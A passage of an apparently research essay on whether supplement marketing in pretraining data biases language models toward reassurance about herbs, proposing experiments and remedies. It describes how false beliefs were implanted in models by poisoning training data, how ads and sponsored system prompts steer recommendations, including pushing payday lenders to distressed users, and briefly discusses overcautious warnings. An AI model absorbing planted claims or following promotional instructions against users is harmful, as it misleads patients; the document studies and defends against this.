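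The team then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on state media. After only 6,400 documents, nearly 80 per cent of its answers to Chinese-language questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. If the training had had no effect, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) adds that state-scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese text, so extra training on Chinese text does not explain the whole shift.

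The 80 per cent figure measures how consistent the change was. It would be 100 per cent even if every answer became only very slightly more favourable. Llama 2 was also trained mostly on English text, and may have been easier to sway on Chinese politics than a newer model would be on turmeric.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted only pages on state outlets' own websites, not copies elsewhere. By this narrower measure, state media made up about 0.2 per cent of the Chinese pages in their web data and 0.19 per cent of the English pages from 2025, both close to the rough estimate of 0.21 per cent for health product pages after the DCLM filter. Their count also shows that the balance between sources can shift without anyone writing more propaganda. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of English state media pages in 2013 and 93 per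 cent in 2025, and Li and colleagues attribute the steepest part of the rise to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. If medical publishers block crawlers and supplement shops don't, future training data could become more commercial in the same way.

#### Do altered facts reach later decisions?

A model might repeat a false claim when asked directly but not use it when giving advice. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with capital cities. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per country, and trained matched versions on the true capitals. They then tested the models in a guessing game, in which a program showed eight city cards and asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. The program then picked the card that best fitted the answers.

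On direct questions, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. In the game, their answers led to the false capital in only 2.7 to 21.3 per cent of rounds, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than the matched models' answers did. A model that calls kava safe when asked directly might therefore still suspect kava when a user describes jaundice.

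The reverse also happened when the researchers halved the dose. The smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one in 63 rounds, but in 26 of those it still preferred the true capital when asked directly. Similarly, a model could correctly answer "Can kava injure the liver?" and still give bad advice, which is another reason to include case descriptions in the test.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. The researchers trained a model on text that included 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76 per cent of the total. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings, mostly using prompts that did not mention arson. The model mentioned arson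 arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure 183, and the others told the same story with different numbers. In a follow-up experiment, the passages gave the correct number, 24, but used the phrase "arrests for arson", and 58 per cent of answers still told the false story. This matters for supplements because much of their marketing contains no specific falsehood to search for. A model could learn to describe a herb as gentle without repeating any sentence from a shop.

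Correcting the models worked less well than direct questions suggested. In one experiment, false capitals had replaced the true ones in the training text. After further training on the truth, the model preferred the true capital in at least 96 per cent of direct comparisons. On an indirect test, however, its answers led to the right card only 10.8 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models that had not been trained on the false capitals scored 88.4 per cent after the same correction. When the original training text had included both the true and the false statements, the corrected model scored 82.7 per cent. Supplement marketing appears on the web alongside accurate text, so this milder result is probably the better guide.

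#### Do models already prefer natural solutions?

*Bioalignment* (Northen and Wang, 2026) measured whether models favour biological or synthetic solutions to engineering problems. One of the 50 prompts asked how to find a material lighter and stronger than carbon fibre. The options included studying the club of a mantis shrimp and running computer simulations. Each model estimated the probability that each option would succeed. A model's score was its average estimate for the biological options minus its average estimate for the synthetic ones.

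If models generally preferred natural things, most scores should have been positive, but only three of the ten clearly were. Among the five small open models, scores ranged from −0.141 for Llama 3B to +0.059 for Mistral 7B, and four of the five were below zero. The commercial models were mixed, ranging from −0.143 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to +0.224 for Claude Opus 4.5, which had helped to write the prompts. This is evidence against a universal preference for nature, but weak evidence about herbs, because herbs are marketed as gentle alternatives and natural structures like mantis shrimp clubs are not.

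Northen and Wang then trained the two lowest-scoring open models on research articles about biological problem-solving. Training on about 5.5 million tokens raised Llama 3B's score from −0.141 to −0.009. Doubling the amount of text raised it to +0.041, and adding more did not raise it further. Qwen 3B received about half a million tokens in question-and-answer form, and its score rose from −0.111 to −0.057. The articles came from journals, so a positive research literature can shift a model's preferences without advertising.

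Each model was compared only with its own earlier version. Without a model trained on other articles, it is hard to say how much of the change came from the praise of biology. Picking the lowest scorers also made some rise likely, because part of an extreme score is usually chance. The scores were also noisy, with the standard training set-up giving +0.082 in one comparison and +0.028 in another.

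### Can a model learn to discount sellers?

The marketing hypothesis would be much weaker if models learned during training that shops are poor sources and absorbed less from them. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) showed that models can do something like this.

The researchers gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on definitions, which stated who each alias stood for, and on questions and answers about the aliases. Every definition began with one of two meaningless strings of letters. Definitions with one string always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did. They then trained the model on new definitions, some with each string, but without any questions. The model learned more from the definitions with the reliable string.

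A model could similarly learn to absorb less from text around an "Add to cart" button. The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, so it might be stronger in commercial models. But it was small, the data were artificial, and the model still absorbed something from the unreliable definitions.

The model learned to treat text as reliable when it agreed with the rest of its training data, whether or not it was true. A shop's description of turmeric closely matches the descriptions in hundreds of other shops, so the same mechanism could make a model trust sellers more.

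Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found that small models favoured correct solutions over random errors, but not over errors that followed a consistent rule. He trained the models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50 per cent of the probability. The largest of the main models gave it 59 per cent when the errors were random, and 48.8 per cent when they followed one false rule. In related tests, false rules won 72 per cent of comparisons when they made up 60 per cent of the text, and 90 per cent when they made up 80 per cent.

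The models did slightly favor the truth over one other kind of consistent error, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Still, supplement marketing resembles a consistent rule more than random noise, because thousands of sellers independently describe their products as gentle and leave out the same warnings. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point with a simplified model, in which "true" comes to mean whatever the training text most often says about a subject.

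*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on invented documents that supported false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. Belief in a claim typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Rewriting the documents to cite real experts, fictional experts or nobody had no strong effect on belief. Disclaimers stating that the text was false reduced belief only in the most implausible claims. The standard FDA disclaimer is much vaguer, so it probably helps even less.

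These results do not contradict those of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, because Slocum's documents all supported the same claim, so the model could not learn that one kind of source was usually wrong. A model could learn this from real web text, but *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that models generally see documents without information about their origin, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by style. A polished affiliate article may look much like a hospital's page.

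*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open models, when given conflicting claims in a prompt, favoured those from governments and newspapers over those from individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models shifted toward a suggested answer even when told in the prompt that its source was right 0 per cent of the time. Both studies tested how models respond to a prompt, not what they absorb in training. They suggest that a model could describe shops as unreliable and still be swayed by their claims.

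### A dose-response experiment

The proposed experiment would start with an open base model such as Olmo 3 7B and continue its pretraining on different text about the same substances. At least five versions are worth comparing:

| Added text | Example for turmeric | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | A shop's description of turmeric capsules | This is the effect under test |
| Marketing without the shop | The same description with no price, brand or button | Shows whether the model discounts sellers |
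| Marketing with warnings | The same description with a caution about the liver | Separates missing warnings from sales language |
| Neutral | How farmers grow and dry turmeric | Shows the effect of extra training and of reading more about turmeric |
| Hazard | A case report of liver injury | Shows whether the test can detect a change at all |

Each version needs the same number of tokens and should mention each substance equally often. The hazard text should usually name the substance before the harm, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that their models learned little when an alias came after the name it stood for. A warning that names the harm first could therefore fail because of its order rather than its content.

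The neutral version is essential because continued training has side effects. After Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false statements about capitals, its accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.39 percentage points. Training on true statements about capitals caused a loss within 0.31 points of that. Without that comparison, the false statements would have seemed to cause the whole decline.

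Each run could contain 100 million tokens, of which 0.3, 1, 3 or 10 million would be about natural substances and the rest would be ordinary web text. The smallest dose, 0.3 per cent, is within the range estimated for health product pages in web corpora. The largest would be about 20,000 pages of 500 tokens each. That is more than Slocum and colleagues usually needed to implant one plausible claim, though these pages would cover many substances. If marketing makes models too trusting of natural substances, reassurance should rise with the dose, at least until it levels off.

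The added text should cover only half of the real substances. Testing the model on the other half shows whether it has learned something general about natural products or only about the substances in the text. If training on marketing for turmeric and ashwagandha also makes the model more reassuring about kava, for example, the effect is general.

Testing with invented plants would prevent differences in real plants' popularity from affecting the results. A researcher could make up 150 plant names, such as "morrowleaf", and randomly assign 50 each to marketing, neutral and hazard text within a single training run. Nobody has studied, sold or eaten these plants, so any difference between the groups must come from the added text or from chance. If a plant appears only in marketing, the model should answer that its safety is unknown.

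Before post-training, the researcher would give every model unfinished sentences and measure the log-odds that it would complete them with "risky" rather than "safe". Some models would then go through identical post-training and answer the full set of questions, including the twin pairs and case descriptions.

Post-training would be the most expensive part. The earlier training, with five versions at four doses and five runs of each, would take 100 runs and 10 billion tokens in total, less than a quarter of the 45 billion in the Olmo 3 family's post-training. A researcher with a limited budget could apply a shortened version of post-training to only the marketing and neutral models at one dose. If that removed the lean, full post-training probably would too, but if the lean survived, full post-training might still remove it.

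### How many questions and how many runs

Suppose the model trained on neutral text gives a reassuring answer to 40 per cent of questions about hazardous substances, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 50 per cent. The usual formula for the number of questions per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise. With *p*₁ = 0.4 and *p*₂ = 0.5, this comes to

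7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 384,

or about 400 after allowing for a few unusable answers. Detecting a rise to 45 per cent would take about 1,530.

These figures assume independent questions. If the researcher asks five questions per substance and answers about the same substance have a correlation of 0.2, the test needs 1.8 times as many questions (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 690 questions on 138 substances. The researcher needs fewer questions if both models answer the same ones, because only the answers that change then have to be counted. If 15 per cent of answers became reassuring and 5 per cent stopped being reassuring, the researcher would need about 155 independent questions.

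Asking each model more questions cannot make up for too few training runs. In the bushfire experiment, three runs on the same posts produced the arson story in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers. Suppose the share of reassuring answers has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between runs of the same version. With three runs per version, a rise of 10 points would only just reach statistical significance. With five runs, a rise of about 6 points would be enough.

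### Results that would count against the claim

The researcher should decide before the experiment how to read each result:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Marketing makes the model no more reassuring than neutral text, even at the highest dose, although hazard text has an effect | Counts against the claim that models carry marketing over into ordinary answers |
| Reassurance rises only when the question follows a product description | The model has learned how advertisements sound |
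| Reassurance rises equally for red yeast rice and lovastatin | The model has become more optimistic in general |
| The rise disappears after post-training | Marketing affects base models, but probably not assistants |
| Marketing with warnings has the same effect as marketing without them | Sales language matters more than omission |

The result in the top row would be the most damaging, but it requires a precise measurement. With 400 independent questions per version, finding no difference would not rule out a true rise of nearly 7 percentage points. Ruling out a rise of 5 points would take about 740 questions per version.

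If shop pages made the model more reassuring with their prices and buttons removed, that would be evidence that models give less weight to what sellers say. It would not refute the claim unless the ordinary shop pages had no effect. It would also suggest that affiliate articles, which can look like independent advice, do more harm per page than shop pages.

### From small models and late training to commercial assistants

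A positive result would show that marketing can make a model too trusting of natural substances, but not that it did so in any existing assistant. The experiment would train the model on the marketing at the very end of pretraining, whereas ordinary pretraining scatters the same pages among trillions of other tokens, and later text may erase some of what the model learned from them. As the training on bushfire posts continued, replies giving the exact figure of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, though the model still usually gave a number far too high.

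Late training could also understate the effect, because the base model's pretraining already included millions of pages of health text, including a great deal of marketing. If the model is already too trusting of herbs, more marketing may change little, just as extra articles had no further effect on Llama 3B after 11 million tokens. The invented plants would help because they don't appear in the pretraining text. Repeating the experiment on a copy of the model saved early in pretraining would also help.

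Model size is harder to allow for because the evidence conflicts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that larger models were better at favouring reliable sources. Among the Qwen2.5 models in the capitals game, false training raised the choice of the false capital by 14.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters but by only 3.1 at 3 billion. However, the choice shifted by 10.3 points in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Waight and colleagues also report that commercial models answer more favourably about China in Chinese than in English, and that this gap increases with model size. Running the marketing and neutral versions on both the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models would at least show whether the effect of supplement marketing grows or shrinks with size.

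Training small models from scratch, with and without supplement marketing in their training data, would remove the timing problem. But models small enough to train many times may contain too little information about most herbs to give meaningful answers about them.

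## Correcting the lean in the data, in training and at answer time

A developer who finds that a model is too trusting of natural substances can change its pretraining text, its post-training, or the documents it retrieves before answering. Changing the pretraining text addresses the suspected cause, but the developer has to repeat at least part of pretraining to see the result. Post-training is cheaper, and changing retrieval requires no training. Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on this bias, so most of the evidence comes from other subjects.

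### Removing sellers' pages or giving them less weight

Most filters select pages by how useful they look, but a filter against marketing has to identify who profits from a page. Work on propaganda offers a precedent. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. To keep Russian state propaganda out of its training data, the developers blocked domains on blacklists of propaganda outlets. They still found propaganda in the remaining text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This second step removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

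A developer could compile a blocklist of supplement shops in the same way. Deleting whole topics is riskier, because documents about herbs include toxicology reports as well as sales pages. It is also unclear how well the propaganda filter worked, because the benchmarks that Bergmanis and colleagues ran on the base model test grammar, reading comprehension, reasoning and exam knowledge, not political slant.

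A blocklist misses sellers it doesn't name, so the developer would probably add a classifier. Suppose 100 documents take a side on whether a herb eases joint pain. Sixty support the claim, 40 of them commercial, and 40 oppose it, none of them commercial. FineMed's classifier found 74 per cent of commercial health documents, so a similar one would remove about 30 of the 40. It would also make mistakes. Only 76 per cent of the documents that FineMed's classifier labelled commercial really were, so about nine of the 39 documents removed here would not be commercial. The result depends on which nine:

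| Documents removed | Supporting | Opposing | Support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 74% of the commercial ones, with no mistakes | 30.4 | 40 | 43% |
| The same, plus nine mistakes spread evenly | 27.3 | 33.8 | 45% |
| The same, plus nine mistakes that all oppose the claim | 30.4 | 30.7 | 50% |
| All the commercial ones, with no mistakes | 20 | 40 | 33% |

A filter meant to remove supplement marketing may also delete articles that debunk a product, because they usually name the brand and repeat its claims. Someone should therefore read a sample of the deleted pages and count the rebuttals.

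Removing sellers' pages does much less to correct for missing warnings. If 100 pages describe a herb, 40 of them belong to sellers, and only six pages, none of them sellers', mention a risk, deleting the sellers' pages raises the share that mention a risk from 6 per cent to 10 per cent. The developer also loses information that few other pages provide, such as a product's ingredients and dose.

Lowering the weight of commercial pages is gentler. If each one counts *w* times as much as an ordinary page, the support ratio in the example is

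(20 + 40*w*) / (60 + 40*w*).

Halving the weight gives 50 per cent, and quartering it gives 43 per cent, the same result as removing 74 per cent of the pages. A hospital page that the classifier mislabels would lose some influence but stay in the corpus. For developers who repeat their highest-scoring pages, as the Olmo 3 team did up to seven times, the easiest version would be to stop repeating pages that sell something.

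Either method has failed if the retrained base model still assigns much higher odds to "safe" for red yeast rice than for lovastatin. That failure would suggest that the lean comes from the pages the filter kept.

### Labelling the source of each page

Another option is to keep the pages but label where they came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for most of pretraining. They used plain text in the final stage so the model would also work without labels. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the performance of ordinary training with a third less data. Putting wikipedia.org before a prompt also made harmful output less likely.

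Labelling pages by type could help a model keep sales language separate from medical information. Suppose a corpus contains equal numbers of shop pages and medical pages about kava, and 2 per cent of the shop pages and 60 per cent of the medical pages mention liver injury. A model that matched the overall frequency would mention it 31 per cent of the time, but labels could let the model learn the rate for each type of page.

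But users don't label their questions, so the model might fall back on the overall rate. The developer could put a medical domain in front of every health question, or use post-training to teach the assistant to answer as if one were there. There appears to be no published test of either approach on supplements. In the experiments on learned source trust, models could absorb less from a source that the rest of their data contradicted, which gives some reason for hope, but the effect was small.

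Domain labels take almost no work to add, because web archives already store each page's address. But they don't reliably show who profits, since a blogger who earns commission may use the same hosting service as one who doesn't. A label such as "sells the product" would be more informative, but assigning it would require a classifier, which would mislabel some pages.

A researcher could test whether labels work by giving the model the same unfinished sentence about kava with a shop's domain in front, with a medical domain in front, and with no domain. If the completion with no domain is close to the one with the shop's domain, the labels have not helped ordinary users.

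### Rewriting pages and adding text about harms

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. They normally ask for a faithful rewrite, which keeps the page's claims. If a shop page says that devil's claw supports comfortable joints and never mentions bile duct stones, a faithful rewrite will do the same.

Rewriting sales pages could even make the problem worse, because it typically strips out the price, the brand and the "Add to cart" button, which a model could use to recognise a sales page. The remaining text may read like an encyclopedia entry with the warnings missing. This is an inference, but the proposed training experiment would test it by comparing shop pages with and without these signs.

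To correct the omission, the developer needs to give the rewriting model the reference standard's entry for the substance and tell it to add any serious risk that the page leaves out. This would be a large job, with 12 to 44 billion tokens to rewrite if health product pages make up 0.21 to 0.75 per cent of a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens. Rewriting only the pages about substances with a known hazard would reduce the total. An error in an entry would spread to every page about that substance, so the developer should check the entries for popular products most carefully.

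Writing new text about harms requires much less. Slocum and colleagues needed 1 to 5 million tokens to make a model believe one invented claim. At that rate, 200 hazards would take 200 million to 1 billion tokens, or less than 0.02 per cent of the same corpus. The real figure could be higher, because Slocum and colleagues trained the model on their documents after pretraining, rather than mixing them with trillions of other tokens.

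The new text has to cover more than statements such as "kava can injure the liver". After Tian and Rizoiu corrected a model's false beliefs about capital cities, the model usually answered direct questions correctly but often failed to use the correct fact in a game. Text about kava should therefore include people who develop jaundice while taking it, doctors who ask about supplements, and pharmacists who check for interactions.

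The added text should also include low-risk substances. If every new document about a herb described liver failure, the model could learn that herbs in general cause it. A document about peppermint tea can accurately say that most people drink it without trouble. If the model starts to warn about liver injury from peppermint, it has learned a stereotype from the added text.

### Grading answers with expert criteria

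Post-training can reward an assistant for mentioning a risk even if most of its pretraining text left that risk out. In one approach, experts write a list of criteria for each question and give each criterion a number of points. A grading model checks which criteria an answer meets, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a user asks, "What are turmeric capsules good for?" The criteria might be:

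| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that liver injury is possible but very rare | +5 |
| Names a symptom that means the user should stop | +3 |
| Explains that capsules can contain far more curcumin than food | +2 |
| Tells the user to avoid turmeric in cooking | −4 |

An answer that praises turmeric and warns only of an upset stomach scores 0. One that names jaundice as a warning sign but also tells the user to give up curry scores −1. An accurate answer can score 10.

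OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) uses this kind of grading to test models. It contains 5,000 health conversations and more than 48,000 grading criteria, which 262 physicians helped to write. One of its themes is how well models respond when the evidence is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 32 per cent and its later o3 model scored 60 per cent. These scores cover all kinds of health questions, so they don't show whether o3 was better at warning about herbs. The two models also differ in many ways besides how OpenAI trained them on health.

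*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that training on such criteria works. It used checklists as the reward in reinforcement learning. Its best method improved *HealthBench* results by more than a quarter, in relative terms, compared with rewarding a single overall rating. Because *HealthBench* also grades by checklist, some of the gain may reflect practice at satisfying checklists.

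The criteria need to name each hazard. A criterion like "mentions relevant risks" leaves relevance to the grading model, which may have been trained on the same marketing as the assistant. Writing specific criteria is expensive and requires people who know about herbal products, which many physicians do not. It would make sense to start with the hazardous substances people ask about most often.

The training examples should also show the assistant how to say that nobody knows. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, training for user satisfaction was especially harmful when the model had no information about a product's feature, because it learned to claim that the product had the feature anyway. A good example answer might explain that nobody has studied a herb in pregnant women, so its safety for them is unknown. The examples should include well-studied herbs too, or the assistant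 may learn to say "unknown" about everything, even the known effect of St John's wort on oral contraceptives.

Post-training may also improve answers to familiar questions without removing the base model's lean. The assistant would then do well when someone asks if kava is safe, but miss kava as a possible cause when a user describes itching and fatigue. Testing it on case descriptions that differ from the training examples would reveal this.

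### Retrieval from vetted sources

Retrieval can supply the missing warning when someone asks a question. The best-known attempt for supplements, by Hou, Bishop and colleagues (2025) in *Improving Dietary Supplement Information Retrieval*, uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities, such as an ingredient and a drug it interacts with. It covers 8,091 supplement ingredients, 163,806 products, 786 diseases and 625 drugs. For each question, the system finds the matching entities, fetches the links around them, and passes these to a language model, which writes the answer.

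The system correctly answered 99 per cent of 1,000 true-or-false questions about effectiveness, compared with 62 per cent for GPT-4o without the database. On multiple-choice questions about interactions with drugs, the scores were 95 and 52 per cent. But the questions came from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's database on herbs, which is also one of the graph's four sources. The test therefore shows that the system can find and use facts it has, but not how often it would lack a fact that a user needs.

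Some of the information in the graph also depends on sellers. Hou, Bishop and colleagues took product names and ingredients from a US database of supplement labels, and the stated purposes of products from Canada's register of licensed natural health products. A system that presented a product's stated purpose as evidence of benefit would repeat the seller's claim.

Ordinary documents are harder to use than a database, because they can contradict each other. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, collected 920 pairs of documents that gave opposite answers to a yes-or-no health question, such as whether coffee can help with weight loss. There were 81 questions, each about a health issue and a possible treatment, with the correct answers based on scientific evidence. The researchers gave models no document, one document, or both in either order:

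| Model | No document | Correct one | Incorrect one | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Meditron3 8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |

A correct document greatly improved GPT-4o's accuracy, and an incorrect one made it less accurate than it was with no document. When it received both, its accuracy fell by 13 percentage points if the incorrect one came first. If larger models behave the same way, the order of search results could change their health advice.

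The correct answer was "no" in 73.5 per cent of cases, so a model that always answered "no" would have beaten Llama in every column except the first. Most of the incorrect documents therefore claimed that the treatment worked. Much of the damage in the third column came from models accepting these unsupported claims of benefit, which is also the main risk with supplement marketing.

The experiment probably overstates how easily a bad page misleads an assistant, because the prompts told the models to base their answers on the documents. The models are also old. But the last two rows are still a useful comparison. Meditron3, which is Llama 3.1 8B with further training on biomedical text, made much better use of correct documents than the original model and resisted incorrect ones better. Post-training and retrieval may therefore work better together than either does alone.

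### Screening the finished answer

Alber and colleagues, who planted medical misinformation in training data, also tested a way to catch the resulting errors. Their program picks out medical terms in an answer, pairs them into relationships such as "this drug treats that disease", and flags the passage if a relationship is missing from a biomedical knowledge graph. It caught 91.9 per cent of passages with harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7 per cent, which implies that about 80 per cent of its flags were correct.

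That last figure would be lower in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rarer. If half the test passages were harmful, the program wrongly flagged about 23 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only 5 per cent of an assistant's answers were harmful, fewer than one in five flags would be correct. Answers about herbs could trigger even more false alarms, because a graph built around conventional medicine may lack true facts about herbs.

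The screen also cannot detect an omission. The over-trusting answer about turmeric may contain only relationships found in the graph. To catch it, the program would also have to look up the substance, list its serious hazards, and check that the answer mentions those relevant to the user. A graph such as the one built by Hou, Bishop and colleagues could supply some of those hazards. Nobody appears to have tested this version. Without a limit on which hazards count, it would fill answers with warnings.

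### How retrieval can bring marketing back

A well-trained model can still give bad advice if it searches the open web and finds sellers. In an early example from 2024, *Search Engines and Generative Artificial Intelligence Integration* found that 44 of 124 online pharmacy recommendations from two AI tools led to rogue pharmacies, and suggested that manipulation of search rankings might be partly to blame.

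Snyder and colleagues published a larger study of sources in November 2026. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that they asked six chatbots questions such as "Are stem cells good for autism?", with locations set in five cities. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, of which 23.4 per cent led to for-profit businesses that sell treatments, 49.1 per cent to research institutions, and only 3.7 per cent to government and other public institutions.

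The share of for-profit links varied enormously by chatbot:

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

Such a wide range suggests that developers can greatly reduce the problem by changing how their systems choose sources. However, the study was about stem cells, and a link to a clinic does not prove that the answer repeated the clinic's claims. A fair test for supplements would record both the source and what the answer took from it.

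About 17 per cent of the for-profit links led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that was not in any of the questions. The researchers believe that these clinics wrote pages about stem cells just to appear in related searches. Supplement sellers could do the same with an obscure herb, and they would face less competition. If no medical institution has written about the herb, every page that matches the question may belong to someone who sells it.

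An approved list of sources would keep those pages out, but then the system may find nothing. It needs a rule for this case, and the safest is to tell the user that no reliable source covers the herb, instead of falling back on the open web or on what the model learned in pretraining.

#### Advertisements next to the question

Advertising creates a similar problem even when the system retrieves nothing. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. In *Ad-verse Effects*, a paper in The Lancet Digital Health, Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) tested how drug advertisements affect 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. As Shryock (2026) describes in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, the models received 33 clinical cases written by physicians, either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. Everything else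 stayed the same, so any consistent difference must come from the advertisement.

*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026) reports that, across 258,559 responses, models chose the advertised drug 35 per cent of the time without the advertisement and 47.6 per cent with it. The advertisement raised this share by more than 20 percentage points for the three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models, but had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models. All of these were versions from February 2026.

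Most shifts were between drugs that were all reasonable for the patient. The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. This is some of the best evidence that a single piece of marketing does not easily persuade recent models to recommend a useless supplement.

The study is weaker evidence about missing warnings, because its main experiment had models choose one of four drugs, and a model that resists recommending a supplement can still leave out its risks when someone asks about it. The advertisements were also clearly labelled, while affiliate articles often are not. Even so, models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9 per cent of the free-text responses that the team checked. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7 per cent of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4 per cent in other responses.

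#### Labels, warnings and tables

Labelling promotional text may not be enough to neutralise it. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) asked models to choose between software tools whose listings were worded differently. Each model chose the listing with more sales language between 68 and 95 per cent of the time, whereas an unbiased model would have chosen it half the time. A "Sponsored" label reduced this preference by 34 percentage points for OpenAI's o4-mini, but by only 3 for DeepSeek-V3. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference to either model.

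Models may be even more likely to trust sales language that sounds medical. Live Science reports that models were less likely to accept misinformation when it appealed to popularity or to a senior doctor's endorsement. Omar told the site that models have learned to distrust the tricks of internet arguments, but not the language of clinical documents. They could therefore trust a supplement page that cites "clinically studied extracts" and lists doses in milligrams.

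Changing how the model compares its options may work better. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* in which the system prompt encouraged a travel assistant to favour sponsored flights that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time, but only 1.0 per cent of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table.

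A user could likewise ask for a table that compares a supplement, the standard drug and no treatment by benefit, harm and quality of evidence. This takes little effort, and an empty "harms" cell is easier to notice than a missing sentence. But the travel assistant was given both prices, while a health assistant has to fill in the harms from its training data or from retrieved pages. If those sources omit liver damage, the table may omit it too.

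A table also helps only if the user asks for it, and some people are least likely to compare options when they most need protection. In another of Maier's tests, the system prompt told models to promote payday lenders, and the ten open models did so in 95.8 per cent of trials with users in financial distress. To protect a frightened patient from a supplement seller, the developer has to keep the promotional instruction or page from reaching the model.

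### Testing for overcorrection

Any of these corrections could make a model too cautious about natural products. The test set therefore needs harmless foods and remedies, such as peppermint tea, porridge oats and turmeric in a curry, as well as hazardous products. A model that warns about more hazards has improved only if it does not also raise many more false alarms.

Suppose a model flags 60 per cent of hazardous natural products and 10 per cent of harmless ones before any correction. One remedy raises these rates to 80 and 27 per cent. Another also raises the rate for hazardous products to 80 per cent but leaves the rate for harmless ones at 10. In signal detection terms, the first remedy has mainly shifted the model's criterion, its threshold for flagging a product, while the second has made the model better at telling the two groups apart. If 50 of every 1,000 questions concern a hazardous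 product and the rest concern harmless ones, both remedies add ten correct warnings, but the first also adds about 160 false ones.

Because of false alarms, some people will give up a food they enjoy, and others will learn to ignore the assistant's warnings, including the one about kava. The test needs enough harmless items to detect false alarms. If a model raises none on 100 harmless items, its actual false-alarm rate could still be about 3 per cent.

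Developers may already be overcautious in some ways. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) found that a health chatbot in use recommended traditional Chinese medicine without any caution in only 3.8 per cent of cases, compared with 7.8 per cent for antibiotics and 94.5 per cent for diagnostic tests. Other models showed the same contrast between tests and medicines. The paper suggests that developers have an incentive to be careful about medicines, whereas patients and health systems bear the cost of unnecessary tests.

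These results count against a simple version of the marketing hypothesis, in which assistants recommend natural remedies freely and caution users only about drugs. But when nearly every answer includes a caution, users learn little from it about which remedies are dangerous. The overcorrection test should therefore also record how often general cautions appear in answers about harmless products.

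A correction also has to preserve the model's accuracy about real benefits, such as that red yeast rice lowers LDL cholesterol and that folic acid before and during early pregnancy prevents some birth defects. The 1,975 authorised health claims that Garg and Fetzer collected are well suited to testing this. If accuracy in English fell from 97 to 90 per cent after a correction, the model would be rejecting nearly 140 more valid claims.

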